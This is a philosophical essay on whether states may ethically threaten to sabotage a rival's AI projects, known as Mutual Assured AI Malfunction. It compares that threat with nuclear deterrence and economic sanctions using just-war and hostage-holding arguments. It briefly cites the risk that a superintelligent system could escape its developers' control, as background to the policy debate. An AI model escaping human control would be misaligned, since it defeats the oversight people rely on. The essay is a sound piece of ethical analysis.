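# Threatening a rival's economic future instead of its people: the ethics of coercion in AI deterrence

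## What nuclear deterrence, economic sanctions and AI deterrence put at risk

Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would punish it or make it futile. Nuclear deterrence threatens to kill a large part of a rival's population, and many philosophers and theologians have objected that this holds people hostage for their government's conduct. Since 2025, some writers on AI policy have proposed that states threaten to sabotage the AI projects of any rival that tries to use AI to dominate the others. The sabotage would leave most of the rival's citizens physically unharmed, though they might lose a great deal of future wealth. If it is wrong to threaten a rival's people, is it also wrong to threaten its prosperity?

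Economic sanctions are the closest thing to a precedent for AI deterrence. Governments have used them for decades to coerce other governments without firing on anyone, and many of the arguments that apply to AI come from the dispute over what sanctions did to ordinary people. Nuclear deterrence, sanctions and AI deterrence differ considerably in the harm they would do to the side that suffers them, so an ethical judgment of them should start with those harms.

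### Nuclear deterrence

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each built nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and strike back. The result was mutual assured destruction (MAD), a condition in which each power can destroy the other's society even after being attacked first. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a 1967 speech, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said that American forces had to be able to absorb an all-out attack on the country's weapons, industry, cities and people, and then damage the attacker so badly that its society would no longer be viable. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, an internal synopsis of his thinking, adds that American forces should limit the damage to the United States and its allies if deterrence failed.

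Officials had estimates of how many deaths "no longer viable" would mean. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) gives preliminary figures for a war that begins with a Soviet first strike and no warning in the West. If military and urban-industrial targets are both attacked, 75 million Americans, 115 million West Europeans and 65 million Soviet citizens die. Even if only military targets are attacked, the figures are 56, 85 and 21 million, or about 160 million people in total, most of them presumably civilians.

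Few of the citizens threatened under mutual assured destruction (MAD) had any say in whether their government attacked anyone. The threat was frightening because it exposed them to harm, and the moral objection to holding hostages starts there. A government that retaliates has also already suffered the attack it hoped to prevent, and killing the other side's citizens brings none of its own back.

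### Economic sanctions

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* defines sanctions as the deliberate withdrawal of customary trade or financial relations, ordered by a state or an international body in response to the target's political behaviour. Comprehensive sanctions restrict nearly all trade and finance with a country, usually with exemptions for goods such as food and medicine. Targeted sanctions apply to particular people or goods, as when a government freezes the bank accounts of another country's leaders or bans weapons sales to that country.

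In the 1990s the United Nations placed comprehensive sanctions on Haiti, the former Yugoslav republics and Iraq. Because of the damage in Iraq, where the number of children who died is still disputed, the UN moved towards targeted sanctions in the next decade. These tend to do much less harm, but one of them, the arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia, kept weapons from Bosnian Muslims who needed them against genocidal attack.

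Legally, a sanction is an order that a state gives to its own citizens, though people speak of "imposing" it on another country. When the UN Security Council mandates sanctions, each member state passes laws that forbid its own people to trade with the target and penalize those who do. Nobody crosses a border or breaks anything, so a defender of sanctions can describe them as a refusal to do business, which sounds far from violence. Critics dispute how well that description defends sanctions when a whole population depended on that trade.

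Most theorists have thought of sanctions as economic pressure, which makes a society poorer until its government gives way. The political scientist Robert Pape, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the target as weighing its political aims against the economic cost of keeping them. Johan Galtung, a founder of peace research, warned that the pressure may at first unite people behind their rulers, and that the hardship needed to split them may in some cases be exceptionally severe. Other sanctions work by denial, which removes the means to carry out a policy whether or not anyone suffers. An arms embargo succeeds in this sense if it keeps the arms out, even if it makes nobody poorer.

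### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The proposal for AI deterrence comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI. The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built such a system might use it to develop weapons that cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents, or might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Either prospect gives rivals a strong motive to stop the project before it succeeds.

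Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a deliberate echo of MAD. Each leading AI power, chiefly the United States and China, threatens to sabotage any AI project that a rival uses to make an aggressive bid for sole dominance. The means range from covert cyberattacks that degrade a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) to physical strikes on data centers, the buildings that house the chips. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already roughly the situation, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To make it stable, they recommend that states tell one another in advance how they would escalate, allow some view into their data centers, and build them far from population centers.

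The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* explains the advice to build at remote sites as a way to keep an attack from growing into a broader conflict. The advice also has a moral benefit, since a strike on a remote site endangers fewer bystanders.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) direct the threat at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy and so build their own successors, rather than at AI in general. They also note that a state under MAIM acts first to stop something it regards as a threat to its survival, whereas under MAD it retaliates after an attack. They compare this with American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme and count it as self-defence. Some of their critics, among them the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman, call the threat unilateral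 and coercive.

Suppose a state carries out the threat. What has its rival lost?

The most immediate loss is the AI project itself. Frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and a successful attack would destroy some of it or leave it idle. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Rehman and his co-authors, who describe the damage as "loss of the program".

The rival would also lose the growth it expected the project to bring, which could be a far larger loss. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that capable AI agents in effect turn capital into labour, so countries with more advanced chips could outcompete the rest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of the participants thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times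 faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Economic growth might speed up comparably, if physical resources allowed. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they make anyone richer. Opinions vary widely, but if those near the upper end are right, the forgone growth (income a society would have gained without the coercive act) would be greater than anything sanctions have ever cost a country.

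The growth a sabotaged country would forgo depends on how narrowly the saboteurs aim. The strategy leaves room for states to strengthen their economies with AI, and a rival that gave up only its most dangerous research might keep most of the ordinary gains. Repeatedly disabling its large data centers would reduce growth far more. In both cases the rival's standing would suffer, because it would have lost its chance at the lead and perhaps its confidence that it can run a major technical program without a foreign government's consent.

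An attack on a rival's AI project would immediately kill few people compared with the tens of millions in the 1962 estimates. A cyberattack on a training run would kill nobody directly, but a missile strike on an isolated data center would do grave harm by killing the people working there.

One reason to be cautious about this comparison is that many data centers do more than train AI. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Gulf, two by direct hits in the United Arab Emirates and one by a near miss in Bahrain (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages reached banking and payments. These were commercial cloud facilities, which rent out computing to many kinds of customers, and not the secluded AI sites that MAIM's proponents have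 in mind. Sabotaging a shared facility would cut off ordinary services along with the AI project.

The other reason is escalation, because the death toll stays low only if the conflict doesn't spread beyond attacks on data centers. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They are also unsure that cyberattacks alone would be enough. Yet they allow that a state might risk nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage.

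AI deterrence resembles sanctions because the main loss is economic, but it also resembles an act of war because the saboteur breaks into or blows up something that belongs to another country. Arguments about impoverishing a population carry over from sanctions to MAIM quite well. The argument that sanctions are only a refusal to trade does not carry over to sabotage, though it might cover blocking the supply of AI hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for powerful states to block them for months or years.

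### Three rules from the ethics of war

Much of the moral argument uses terms from just-war theory, which covers when and how it is permissible to fight. Suppose an air force bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the blast will kill some people in the houses next door.

Non-combatant immunity, which just-war theorists also call discrimination, is the rule that civilians must not be the intended target of an attack. An air force may aim at a factory but not at houses. The legal version comes from a protocol to the Geneva Conventions, reprinted in Crimes of War's *Art 51*, and also covers some threats. It prohibits "acts or threats of violence" whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians.

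Under the doctrine of double effect, bombing the factory could be permissible even though the air force knows that civilians will die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. On this view, a pilot who bombed the houses to break the enemy's morale would act wrongly, even if the same number of people died.

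Proportionality limits what double effect allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war states that harm to non-combatants must be proportionate to the goals of the attack. Civilian deaths next door might be proportionate if the attack stops the shells that supply an invasion, but would not be if it destroys an almost empty warehouse.

Philosophers developed these rules mainly for killing. They agree much less on whether the rules also apply to making people poorer or keeping them from becoming richer, and they take three main positions. The first is that a state may threaten a rival's prosperity where it may not threaten its people, as long as nobody falls below a basic level of food, health and shelter. The second is that economic coercion is a form of siege and is wrong because, like other sieges, it makes civilians suffer in order to pressure their rulers. The third is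 that a threat should be judged by its expected harm compared with the alternatives, with no special weight given to whether it falls on lives or income.

The disagreement is about whether the rival's lost prosperity is what makes the threat work or a side effect of stopping a dangerous project, whether losing growth that has not happened yet harms people, and whether economic loss kills.

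## Why holding a population hostage is thought wrong

Critics of nuclear deterrence often say that it holds whole populations hostage. A state does this when it threatens to harm people, whatever they have done, in order to influence their government. The philosopher Steven Lee subtitled his 1985 article on the morality of nuclear deterrence *Hostage Holding and Consequences*. Critics who use the word "hostage" may be making any of at least four complaints, and some of these, but not all, might apply to a state that threatened only its rival's prosperity.

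In an invented case, a man learns that his neighbour is planning to burn down his house. He kidnaps the neighbour's daughter and says he will kill her if the house burns. In a second version, he leaves the daughter at home but gets control of the family's savings, much of which belongs to her, and says he will wipe them out if the house burns. He is trying to prevent a crime in both versions, so if he acts wrongly, the fault is in his method.

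### Babies on bumpers and hostages who lead normal lives

The best-known illustration of the hostage objection comes from the Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey. The political theorist Michael Walzer quotes it at length in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Ramsey imagined a holiday weekend on which nobody dies on American roads because every driver has discovered a baby tied to their front bumper. He wrote that this would be no way to regulate traffic, even if it worked perfectly, because it makes innocent lives the direct object of attack and uses them as a mere means of restraining drivers.

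Walzer thinks the analogy is misleading. Ramsey's babies would probably be traumatized for life. They resemble the civilians whom German officers forced to ride on military trains during the Franco-Prussian War, to discourage saboteurs. Americans and Russians under nuclear threat, by contrast, were "hostages who lead normal lives", in Walzer's phrase. Missiles can threaten people who have not been captured, so deterrence neither injures nor confines its hostages. The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm had predicted that living under constant threat would turn people into barbarians, but Walzer knew of no evidence for this. He suspected that deterrence lasted because it was easy to live with. If governments had needed to lock up millions of people to keep the peace, nobody would have accepted the policy for long.

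In law, too, a hostage is a captive. The US Department of Justice's *Hostage Taking* defines the crime as seizing or detaining someone and threatening to kill, injure or keep detaining them in order to compel a third party to act or refrain from acting. The 1979 UN hostage convention, quoted by the political science site Good Authority, includes states among the third parties. Legally, then, the citizens of a nuclear power are not hostages, because nobody has detained them. The daughter in the second version of the story is not a hostage either, because the kidnapper has only her money.

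Suppose the kidnapper never takes the daughter captive or touches her, but keeps a rifle trained on her bedroom window without her knowing. Her life is perfectly normal, but what he is doing to her still seems terrible. The nearest thing in the literature to a reply to Walzer's observation is a remark in the philosopher Jeff McMahan's *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985) that the primary victims of deterrence are the people who would die if it failed. McMahan was answering a different claim, that deterrence corrupts the officials who run it, but the remark applies equally well here. He also thought that deterrence had some present victims, including people psychologically damaged by the fear and people made poorer by their governments' heavy spending on weapons.

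Walzer did not think that letting people live ordinary lives excused threatening to kill them. He compares the threat to a police force preventing murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends, which would be repugnant even if the police never had to kill anyone.

Like a nuclear threat, a threat against prosperity lets people get on with their lives, at least while it remains only a threat. But people can lose out even when the economic threat succeeds. If a government gives up an AI project for fear of sabotage, its citizens lose whatever growth the project would have brought, whereas citizens lose nothing they had a right to when nuclear weapons deter their government from attacking. Sanctions, once in force, also cause hardship while the other government is still deciding what to do. Walzer could call nuclear deterrence bloodless because its hostages had so far lost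 nothing, which is often untrue of people subjected to economic coercion.

### Killing and the risk of killing

One objection to the kidnapper is that he is prepared to kill. Killing innocent people is wrong, and it is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do something wrong. A credible nuclear threat requires somebody to intend such killing if the enemy attacks, so the threat is wrong even if it works and nobody dies. Ramsey and Walzer both argue along these lines, and by this reasoning the kidnapper does wrong even if he fully expects to send the daughter home. Yet, as the philosopher Gregory Kavka pointed out in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, such an intention may prevent serious offences without harming anyone. McMahan attacks the argument with a story about two countries that face the same nuclear enemy. Sinceria's leaders firmly intend to retaliate, while Incertia's leaders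 have moral scruples and leave the question open. The enemy senses this hesitation and is more likely to attack Incertia, so that on balance Incertia is more likely than Sinceria to use its weapons. By the objection's reasoning, only Sinceria does wrong, which McMahan finds absurd. When the kidnapper threatens the savings instead, he no longer intends to kill, so the argument needs a new first premise, such as "It is wrong to wipe out an innocent family's savings." That wrong is much less grave, and defenders of economic coercion dispute the equivalent premise for states, that it is wrong to make a rival's population poorer.

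McMahan prefers an argument about risk. Other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing something wrong, or to support a policy that carries such a risk. Any nuclear deterrent that the citizens of a democracy could support carries a risk that their government will commit mass murder in their name, so, other things being equal, they should not support it.

Nuclear deterrence also wrongs the people it threatens, even if the missiles are never launched. Nobody may expose innocent people to a serious risk of death without their consent, and deterrence does this to millions.

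The strength of these arguments depends on how likely the killing is. McMahan imagines a head of state who threatens to fire but never would, and without whose order nobody else can. The bluff protects millions of people and endangers nobody on the other side, and McMahan thinks the leader would have a duty to keep it up. Real deterrents are different because they depend on a long chain of officers whom the armed forces select partly for their willingness to fire on command. Even then, McMahan allows that the risk might be worth taking if giving up deterrence would be far worse.

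The kidnapper who threatens the family's savings puts nobody's life at risk, at least directly. He imposes a financial risk the family never agreed to, but people constantly do this to one another. Someone who opens a bakery across the street from another bakery may well ruin its owner, and needs no permission to open it. If the kidnapper carries out his threat and later repents, he can also repay the money, whereas he could not have brought the daughter back to life.

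The exception is a family so poor that it needs the savings for food or medicine. Someone who threatens those savings is also threatening lives, though the harm would come more slowly. The objection about risk applies again, and it is stronger the more likely the family is to go hungry or fall ill. The same is true of a country, which is why the evidence on whether economic loss causes deaths matters so much. Sabotage could also escalate, so a state that threatens only computers might still expose a great many people to a risk of death.

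### Using people, and what they have done to deserve it

Ramsey's phrase "mere means" expresses the complaint that it is wrong to use people, without their agreement, to control somebody else. A hostage-taker threatens one person in order to control another, so hostage-taking is wrong. This argument does not depend on anyone dying, and it has little to do with how bad the harm is.

The objection therefore applies to threatening the daughter's savings as well. The kidnapper would want her to lose the money only because her father would hate it. Once the house has burned down, wiping out her savings will not rebuild it. *Morality and Paradoxical Deterrence* (Lee, 1985) describes the same oddity in nuclear strategy, where threatening to retaliate is rational but retaliating after the threat has failed is not. In both cases, the harm is useful to the threatener only as a means of pressure. Sanctions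 that work by economic pressure share this feature, and critics who compare them to sieges rely heavily on it.

Still, most people tolerate some use of others as leverage when the harm is small. Rail workers on strike put pressure on their employer by stranding its passengers. Newspapers sometimes say the strikers are holding commuters hostage, but few readers conclude that a strike is as bad as a kidnapping. Perhaps using people as leverage is seriously wrong only when they have a strong claim to be spared the harm. If so, the objection applies to threats against people's prosperity, but less strongly than to threats against their lives, and how much less depends on what they stand to lose.

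Ramsey thought that a state could avoid the complaint by aiming at something other than people. Walzer reports that he defended nuclear strikes on military forces and, at various times, on isolated economic targets, provided that the damage was proportionate. The strikes would not be aimed at civilians, but they would kill many as a side effect, and that prospect would frighten the enemy. Walzer answers that strikes that killed only a few civilians could play no part in Ramsey's strategy. Ramsey relies on the deaths that he says he does not intend, so he must accept responsibility for them.

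This reply can be used to test other threats by asking whether they would still work if the population came to no harm. The threat to the savings would not. The answer is less clear for AI deterrence, because sabotage can stop a project even if no one ends up poorer.

The last complaint is that the hostages are innocent. Philosophers say that people are liable to a harm if their own conduct means that it would not wrong them, as when someone defending himself hurts an attacker. It is wrong to threaten people with harms to which they are not liable, and most citizens of a nuclear power have done nothing that makes them liable to be killed. Walzer contrasts nuclear deterrence with the gallows, which in principle only the guilty need fear. He writes that the people whom American planners were preparing to kill were as removed from their leaders' weapons as Americans were from their own.

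The argument that citizens share responsibility for what their government does, particularly if they elected it, could hardly extend to small children, or to people in neutral countries who would die from the fallout. It can also lead to the view that the opening passage of Gerald Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* attributes to terrorists, that all members of a society are appropriate objects for violence.

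The daughter is just as innocent when the kidnapper threatens her savings as when he threatens her life. But someone who is not liable to be killed may still be liable to lose some money. Citizens whose taxes fund an aggressive project might owe part of the cost of stopping it. That would justify imposing only a limited loss on them, and none on their children.

A more direct answer is to threaten the people responsible. Sagan (2023), in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes that the United States aim its nuclear weapons at an adversary's military power and senior leaders, and refuse to threaten civilians even in response to attacks on American civilians. Similarly, the kidnapper could threaten only the father's own money, just as governments freeze the bank accounts of foreign leaders. Sabotaging a single AI project comes closer to this than trying to wreck a whole economy, though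 ordinary people would still lose any benefits the project would have brought them.

### A lesser wrong, if it replaces the greater one

McMahan observes that any conditions that release someone from a stronger duty also release them from a weaker one, but not the other way round. If the duty not to kill the daughter is stronger than the duty not to take her savings, an emergency grave enough to excuse killing her would also excuse taking her savings, and some lesser emergencies would excuse only taking her savings.

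Walzer thought nuclear deterrence was excusable only as an emergency measure. He held that the threat was immoral but that states facing a nuclear adversary had no practical alternative, and wrote that "we threaten evil in order not to do it". McMahan calls this last claim absurd, since a state that gave up its nuclear weapons could not use them at all. Lee (1993), in *The moral problem*, is closer to Walzer in thinking that nuclear weapons appear to make morality conflict with itself as well as with prudence.

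Walzer added that states must look for other ways of keeping the peace and even take risks to find them. On his view, a state that could protect itself by threatening a rival's prosperity instead of its people would have a strong reason to do so. But under MAIM, the United States and China would presumably keep their nuclear weapons and threaten each other's AI projects as well. If so, they couldn't justify the new threat by saying it is milder than the nuclear one, because they would be making both.

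## The case for allowing threats to prosperity

A threat to a rival's prosperity needs its own justification if it adds to the nuclear threat instead of replacing it. The Jesuit priest Drew Christiansen and Gerard Powers offered one for sanctions in a 1995 essay, *Economic Sanctions and Just-War Doctrine*. They were responding to the argument that comprehensive sanctions are always wrong because they hurt civilians, often on purpose, and the rules of war forbid hurting civilians on purpose.

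Christiansen and Powers denied that non-combatant immunity, a rule of war, applies to sanctions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that the rule exists to keep a war from turning into total war, which has no limits. They argued that sanctions are an alternative to war and should aim to prevent the fighting altogether. They also thought that carefully designed and monitored sanctions would do less harm than war. The harm builds up slowly, which leaves time to relieve it or to negotiate.

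### The basic-rights threshold

Christiansen and Powers replace immunity with a distinction between basic rights and "lesser rights and enjoyments". In their view, a government may temporarily make daily life worse for another country's people to restore the more basic rights of others, as long as it doesn't endanger their survival or severely damage their health. Their humanitarian proviso sets a basic-rights threshold below which coercion may not push anyone. Civilians must be safe from "grave and irreversible harm", and sanctions must leave them with food, medicine and shelter.

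Above the threshold, a government may even harm civilians intentionally. Suppose it bans imports of another country's coffee, hoping that growers who lose their income will complain to their rulers. If non-combatant immunity applied, it would rule this out. Christiansen and Powers could allow the ban, as long as the growers could still feed their families and see a doctor.

This position could help a defender of AI deterrence. A country that lost a frontier AI project would still have its farms, hospitals and houses, and it wouldn't matter whether the saboteur wanted its citizens to be poorer or merely expected it.

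Christiansen and Powers compare war to the death penalty, and sanctions to attaching someone's assets in a civil case, which stops the owner from selling or hiding them before the case ends. Many people who think no state should ever execute anyone are happy for courts to attach assets.

The philosopher Joy Gordon (1999), in *Economic Sanctions, Just War Doctrine, and the "Fearful Spectacle of the Civilian Dead"*, objects that the comparison assumes everyone starts out with plenty. Taking $1,000 from someone with $50,000 in stocks and an income of $80,000 is a nuisance. For a poor family, the same $1,000 may be the deposit on an apartment that would have got them out of a homeless shelter, or the winter's heating oil, and repaying them in spring doesn't undo the harm of months without heat.

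Christiansen and Powers could agree with all of this, since their proviso forbids exactly that kind of harm. But it means that a policy must be judged by how the loss falls on the poorest people in the target country, not by the average loss. That depends largely on the government there, which has strong reasons to look after its army and its friends first. The proviso is also unclear about some losses. A teenager who leaves school because her father's factory has closed still has food, medicine and shelter, but she may never return to school.

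The comparison is also weak because courts are supposed to be impartial, while a government that imposes sanctions is usually a party to the dispute. Christiansen and Powers therefore require a multilateral body to impose them, although PRIO's *When Are Economic Sanctions Morally Justified?* points out that sanctions are generally lawful without a Security Council mandate. In *Secondary Economic Sanctions* (2016), the philosopher Cécile Fabre rejects the requirement as a general rule. She is defending sanctions against foreign companies that do business with governments guilty of grievous human rights violations, and the victims of those violations shouldn't have to wait for a vote. The requirement seems more important for AI deterrence, where the state that judges a project too dangerous may also stand to gain most from its failure.

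### Bad design, or a bad instrument?

Gordon thinks sanctions against a whole economy are a form of siege, however well they are designed. George Lopez replied in *More Ethical than Not* (1999) that where sanctions had gone wrong, it was because governments had designed them unimaginatively and carried them out poorly. He argued that multilateral sanctions were more finely tuned by the late 1990s. They aimed to change what a country's leaders stood to gain or lose from an abhorrent policy, and better design could make them both more ethical and more likely to work. In *In Defense of Smart Sanctions* (2012), he accused Gordon of an "early '90s hangover", meaning that Gordon judged all sanctions by those on Iraq, Yugoslavia and Haiti.

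Lopez has a point, because a few disasters don't show that every use of an instrument is wrong. But his later writing gives a reason to worry about relying on good design as a safeguard. In *Time to Recalibrate US Sanctions for Human Rights*, written at the end of President Biden's first year in office, he recalls that governments were meant to choose from a menu of targeted sanctions to fit the offence, but powerful Western governments had often imposed them "in full combination". Iran, Venezuela and Syria had suffered the most economic pain, for little political result. Lopez still thought the damage could be fixed, and proposed a special banking channel for humanitarian supplies to Syria and a monitored programme under which Venezuela could sell oil to pay for essentials.

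The threshold is hard to police, largely because ten measures together might push people below it even if no single one does. The government that would have to notice is also the one applying the pressure. Sabotage could accumulate in the same way. A cyberattack that ruins one training run leaves nobody without food, but if the rival starts again elsewhere, the saboteur may move on to data centers and then to the power supply, which hospitals also depend on.

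### Who may be made to pay

Christiansen and Powers ask how much civilians may lose, whereas Fabre, in her book *Economic Statecraft* (2018), asks who has a right not to lose it. She argues that people have a presumptive right to trade with one another, including across borders, so a government owes a justification even to its own exporters when it stops them from trading.

Lisa Hecht's 2020 review sets out Fabre's justification for sanctions in three steps. People whose business contributes to human rights violations, such as an oil company's supplying a murderous regime, have no right to that business, so sanctions don't wrong them. Others contribute nothing but have a duty to help the victims, or to make up for having profited from their mistreatment. Sanctions may impose costs on them that they already had a duty to bear. Finally, sanctions may impose costs on people who have no such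 duty, including innocent citizens of the target state, if this is the lesser evil.

Christian Barry's review of *Economic Statecraft* shows that each step has limits. The duty to protect strangers doesn't require anyone to accept a less than flourishing life. A low-level employee of an arms manufacturer, or someone who merely voted for the regime, contributes so little to the abuses that imposing a very large loss on them could be disproportionate. Governments also seldom know what their sanctions will do, and Fabre thinks they should usually hold back when in doubt. She prefers narrow sanctions against people who, on strong evidence, contribute significantly to the abuses. *Economic Sanctions and Just War Theory* (2024) similarly concludes that sanctions on particular individuals, or on goods used in human rights violations, can be proportionate and discriminate, while other sanctions are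 not.

If a rival's AI project were an attempt to dominate other countries, Fabre's reasoning would extend naturally to the officials and companies running it. They would have no right to continue, so they would have no grounds to complain about losing their investment. But a nurse whose pension fund owned some of the company's shares might be liable to lose a little, though not her pension.

Barry thinks Fabre's caution may rest on too favorable a view of doing nothing. A government that lets its companies buy a dictator's oil treats the oil as his to sell, and the money helps keep him in power. If so, a government that declines to impose sanctions may be contributing to his abuses.

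Noam Zohar (1993), in *Boycott, Crime and Sin*, bases an argument for sanctions on the duty not to contribute to wrongdoing, which he takes from Jewish law, particularly the medieval scholar Nachmanides. He argues that a state is an accomplice if it sells weapons to a government it suspects will use them on its own people. It must stop selling even if that government can easily buy the weapons elsewhere, because the aim is to avoid complicity. Ellis (2013), in *Ethics of Economic Sanctions*, defends a similar duty. On this view, the state that keeps trading, rather than the one that stops, has to justify itself.

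It is hard to know which sales to stop. Armies need food as well as weapons, and few people would accept a duty to stop selling food to any country whose army commits atrocities. Oil fuels the tanks used in ethnic cleansing, but it also heats homes, and civilians may freeze without it. Zohar tentatively suggests a limited military operation, perhaps under the United Nations, to make sure only civilians get the oil. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the regime might take it by force.

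Advanced AI chips are like oil in this respect, since the same chips might train a system for cyberwarfare or one that reads X-rays. The clean-hands argument gives a state a reason not to sell them to a rival it suspects of planning something terrible, but no reason to sabotage computers the rival already has, because leaving those computers alone wouldn't make the state an accomplice.

### South Africa, children and dissenters

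Zohar contrasts Nachmanides with Maimonides, who held citizens responsible for acquiescing in their rulers' sins, which would justify a full embargo. Christiansen and Powers make a similar argument about white South Africans under apartheid. They think people who support a policy or fail to oppose it share responsibility for it, at least in a democracy where they can oppose it without serious penalties. Sanctions may therefore target them directly. According to a note in Pattison (2015), *The Morality of Sanctions*, McMahan holds that many adult civilians may have contributed enough to an injustice to have no valid complaint about economic hardship, even though they are not liable to military attack.

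The argument has an awkward result when applied to AI. Americans can vote and demonstrate against their country's AI projects much more safely than Chinese citizens can against theirs. So if failing to oppose a project makes people liable to lose money, China would have a better claim to impoverish Americans than the United States would have to do the same to the Chinese.

One argument for sanctions on South Africa was that black South Africans, whom they hit hardest, had consented to them. Several sections of the black population openly supported the sanctions. Gordon accepts that this changes the ethics of the case, but says it no more justifies sanctions elsewhere than a boxer's consent to a fight justifies hitting strangers. Pattison defends sanctions but doubts that consent to them is likely to be free. Even if most people consent, some won't. It is hard to imagine many Americans or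 Chinese inviting a foreign government to wreck their data centers. Some might be grateful afterwards if the project had been dangerous enough, but that wouldn't mean they had agreed to it.

Neither consent nor shared responsibility can justify harming children, and shared responsibility can't justify harming dissenters either. Dursun Peksen's *Political Effectiveness, Negative Externalities, and the Ethics of Economic Sanctions* notes that the damage from sanctions falls disproportionately on opposition groups and marginalized people, while the elite and its supporters remain insulated. Sanctions that work by getting people to protest may also expose the protesters to arrest or worse.

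A better reply to the objection admits that children and dissenters are not liable to any harm, but argues that a government may sometimes impose small losses on them anyway. Governments do this to their own citizens when they tax them to pay for disaster relief. If an embargo makes a five-year-old's parents poorer and she gets fewer toys, she has lost something through no fault of her own. But if the embargo is helping to stop a massacre, it is hard to believe that anyone has wronged her. The political theorist Avia Pasternak and a co-author defend sanctions that affect ordinary Russians during the war in Ukraine, but they accept that innocent people in dire need would still be entitled to help, and that governments would have to drop the sanctions if the effects became devastating enough.

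### Is a rival's AI project a just cause?

The reply about the five-year-old depends on the massacre, because even a small deliberate loss would be hard to justify without a cause of that kind.

In mainstream just-war theory, the causes that justify war are defending against an actual or imminent attack and stopping extremely serious human rights violations. Some theorists, such as Mark Amstutz, allow sanctions for serious injustices that would not justify a war. But writers who apply just-war principles to sanctions usually reject using them against attacks that are not imminent. Gordon quotes the theologian John Howard Yoder's rule that the offence must be "actual, not only possible".

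She applies the rule to Iraq. The sanctions began because Iraq invaded Kuwait, but they were still in force eight years after it withdrew. By then the justification was that Iraq could produce chemical and biological weapons. Gordon answers that having the means to make a weapon is very different from using one, and that any country with a pharmaceutical or pesticide industry has the means. A data center is also only a means, which may one day train a system that a government may then decide to use against others. By Yoder's standard, having the means is not a just cause. If it were, the United States and China would each have a just cause against the other.

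But the imminence rule was made for bombing and shooting, and Ellis argues that the premises behind just-war principles do not always hold for sanctions. She thinks certain sanctions can count as self-defence or the defence of others. If a man has been talking about killing you, you may refuse to lend him money for a gun, even though you may not shoot him for the talk alone. International practice is also more permissive than Yoder is. The UN Charter allows the Security Council to order preventive action against a threat to peace, and in December 2017 the Council restricted North Korea's oil supplies to hinder its nuclear programme. Sabotage needs a stronger justification than sanctions, however, because it is closer to breaking into the man's garage and smashing the gun he is building than to refusing him a loan.

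The imminence rule exists because waiting is usually wise. The danger may pass, and if it doesn't, there will normally still be time to act. Proponents of MAIM deny that there would be time once a rival had built superintelligence or lost control of it. If they are right, the last chance to prevent the harm could come well before any attack was imminent.

This is a serious argument, but governments that start preventive wars say much the same thing. It needs evidence about a particular project, not just a general fear of falling behind. Hendrycks and Khoja help their case by directing the threat at fully autonomous AI research, which an inspector could at least look for. Even so, a rival might be doing such research only because it fears that others will do it first. A state with a similar project is in a particularly weak position to make this argument. Fabre argues that a government with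 a poor human rights record may sometimes still condemn another's, but here the accuser would be creating the same danger it claimed to be defending itself against.

A rival's AI project is therefore not a just cause merely because it is large or ahead. Good evidence that its leaders intend to dominate other states, or are running it with reckless disregard for everyone's safety, could justify threatening a limited economic loss while falling short of justifying a war. A government making such a threat would have to meet several further conditions:

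- It tells the rival exactly which conduct would trigger the threat and what would end it, and it accepts the same restrictions on its own projects.
- It has tried less coercive means, such as negotiation and inspections, unless they would plainly be useless.
- It has a reasonable chance of stopping the project. Sanctions have a mixed record here: the most comprehensive study found that they achieved their stated aims in about a third of cases, and Robert Pape credits them with clear success in only about 5 percent.
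- It aims at the project and the people responsible for it. Christiansen and Powers would allow it to aim at the wider economy as well, but Fabre's preference for narrow measures is safer when nobody can predict the effects.
- It keeps everyone in the rival country above the basic-rights threshold. It has to judge this by the poorest people there and by the combined effect of all its measures, and it must stop if they fall below.
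- The harm it expects to prevent is much greater than the harm it expects to cause, including any war that the sabotage might start.
- Someone other than the rival's main competitor has examined the evidence and agrees that the danger is real.

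## The case that economic coercion is a form of siege

Christiansen and Powers would let a government make another country's civilians poorer on purpose, as long as nobody fell below the basic-rights threshold. Gordon objects that besieging armies have always fought this way. A siege makes the people of a city suffer until their leaders give in, and comprehensive sanctions do the same to a whole country. Non-combatant immunity forbids sieges, so it must also forbid comprehensive sanctions.

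She was writing about Iraq in 1999 and cited an estimate that sanctions had killed 237,000 young children there, though researchers still dispute such counts. Her argument doesn't depend on that estimate, because if it succeeds, comprehensive sanctions are wrong because of how they work, even where they do less damage than they did in Iraq.

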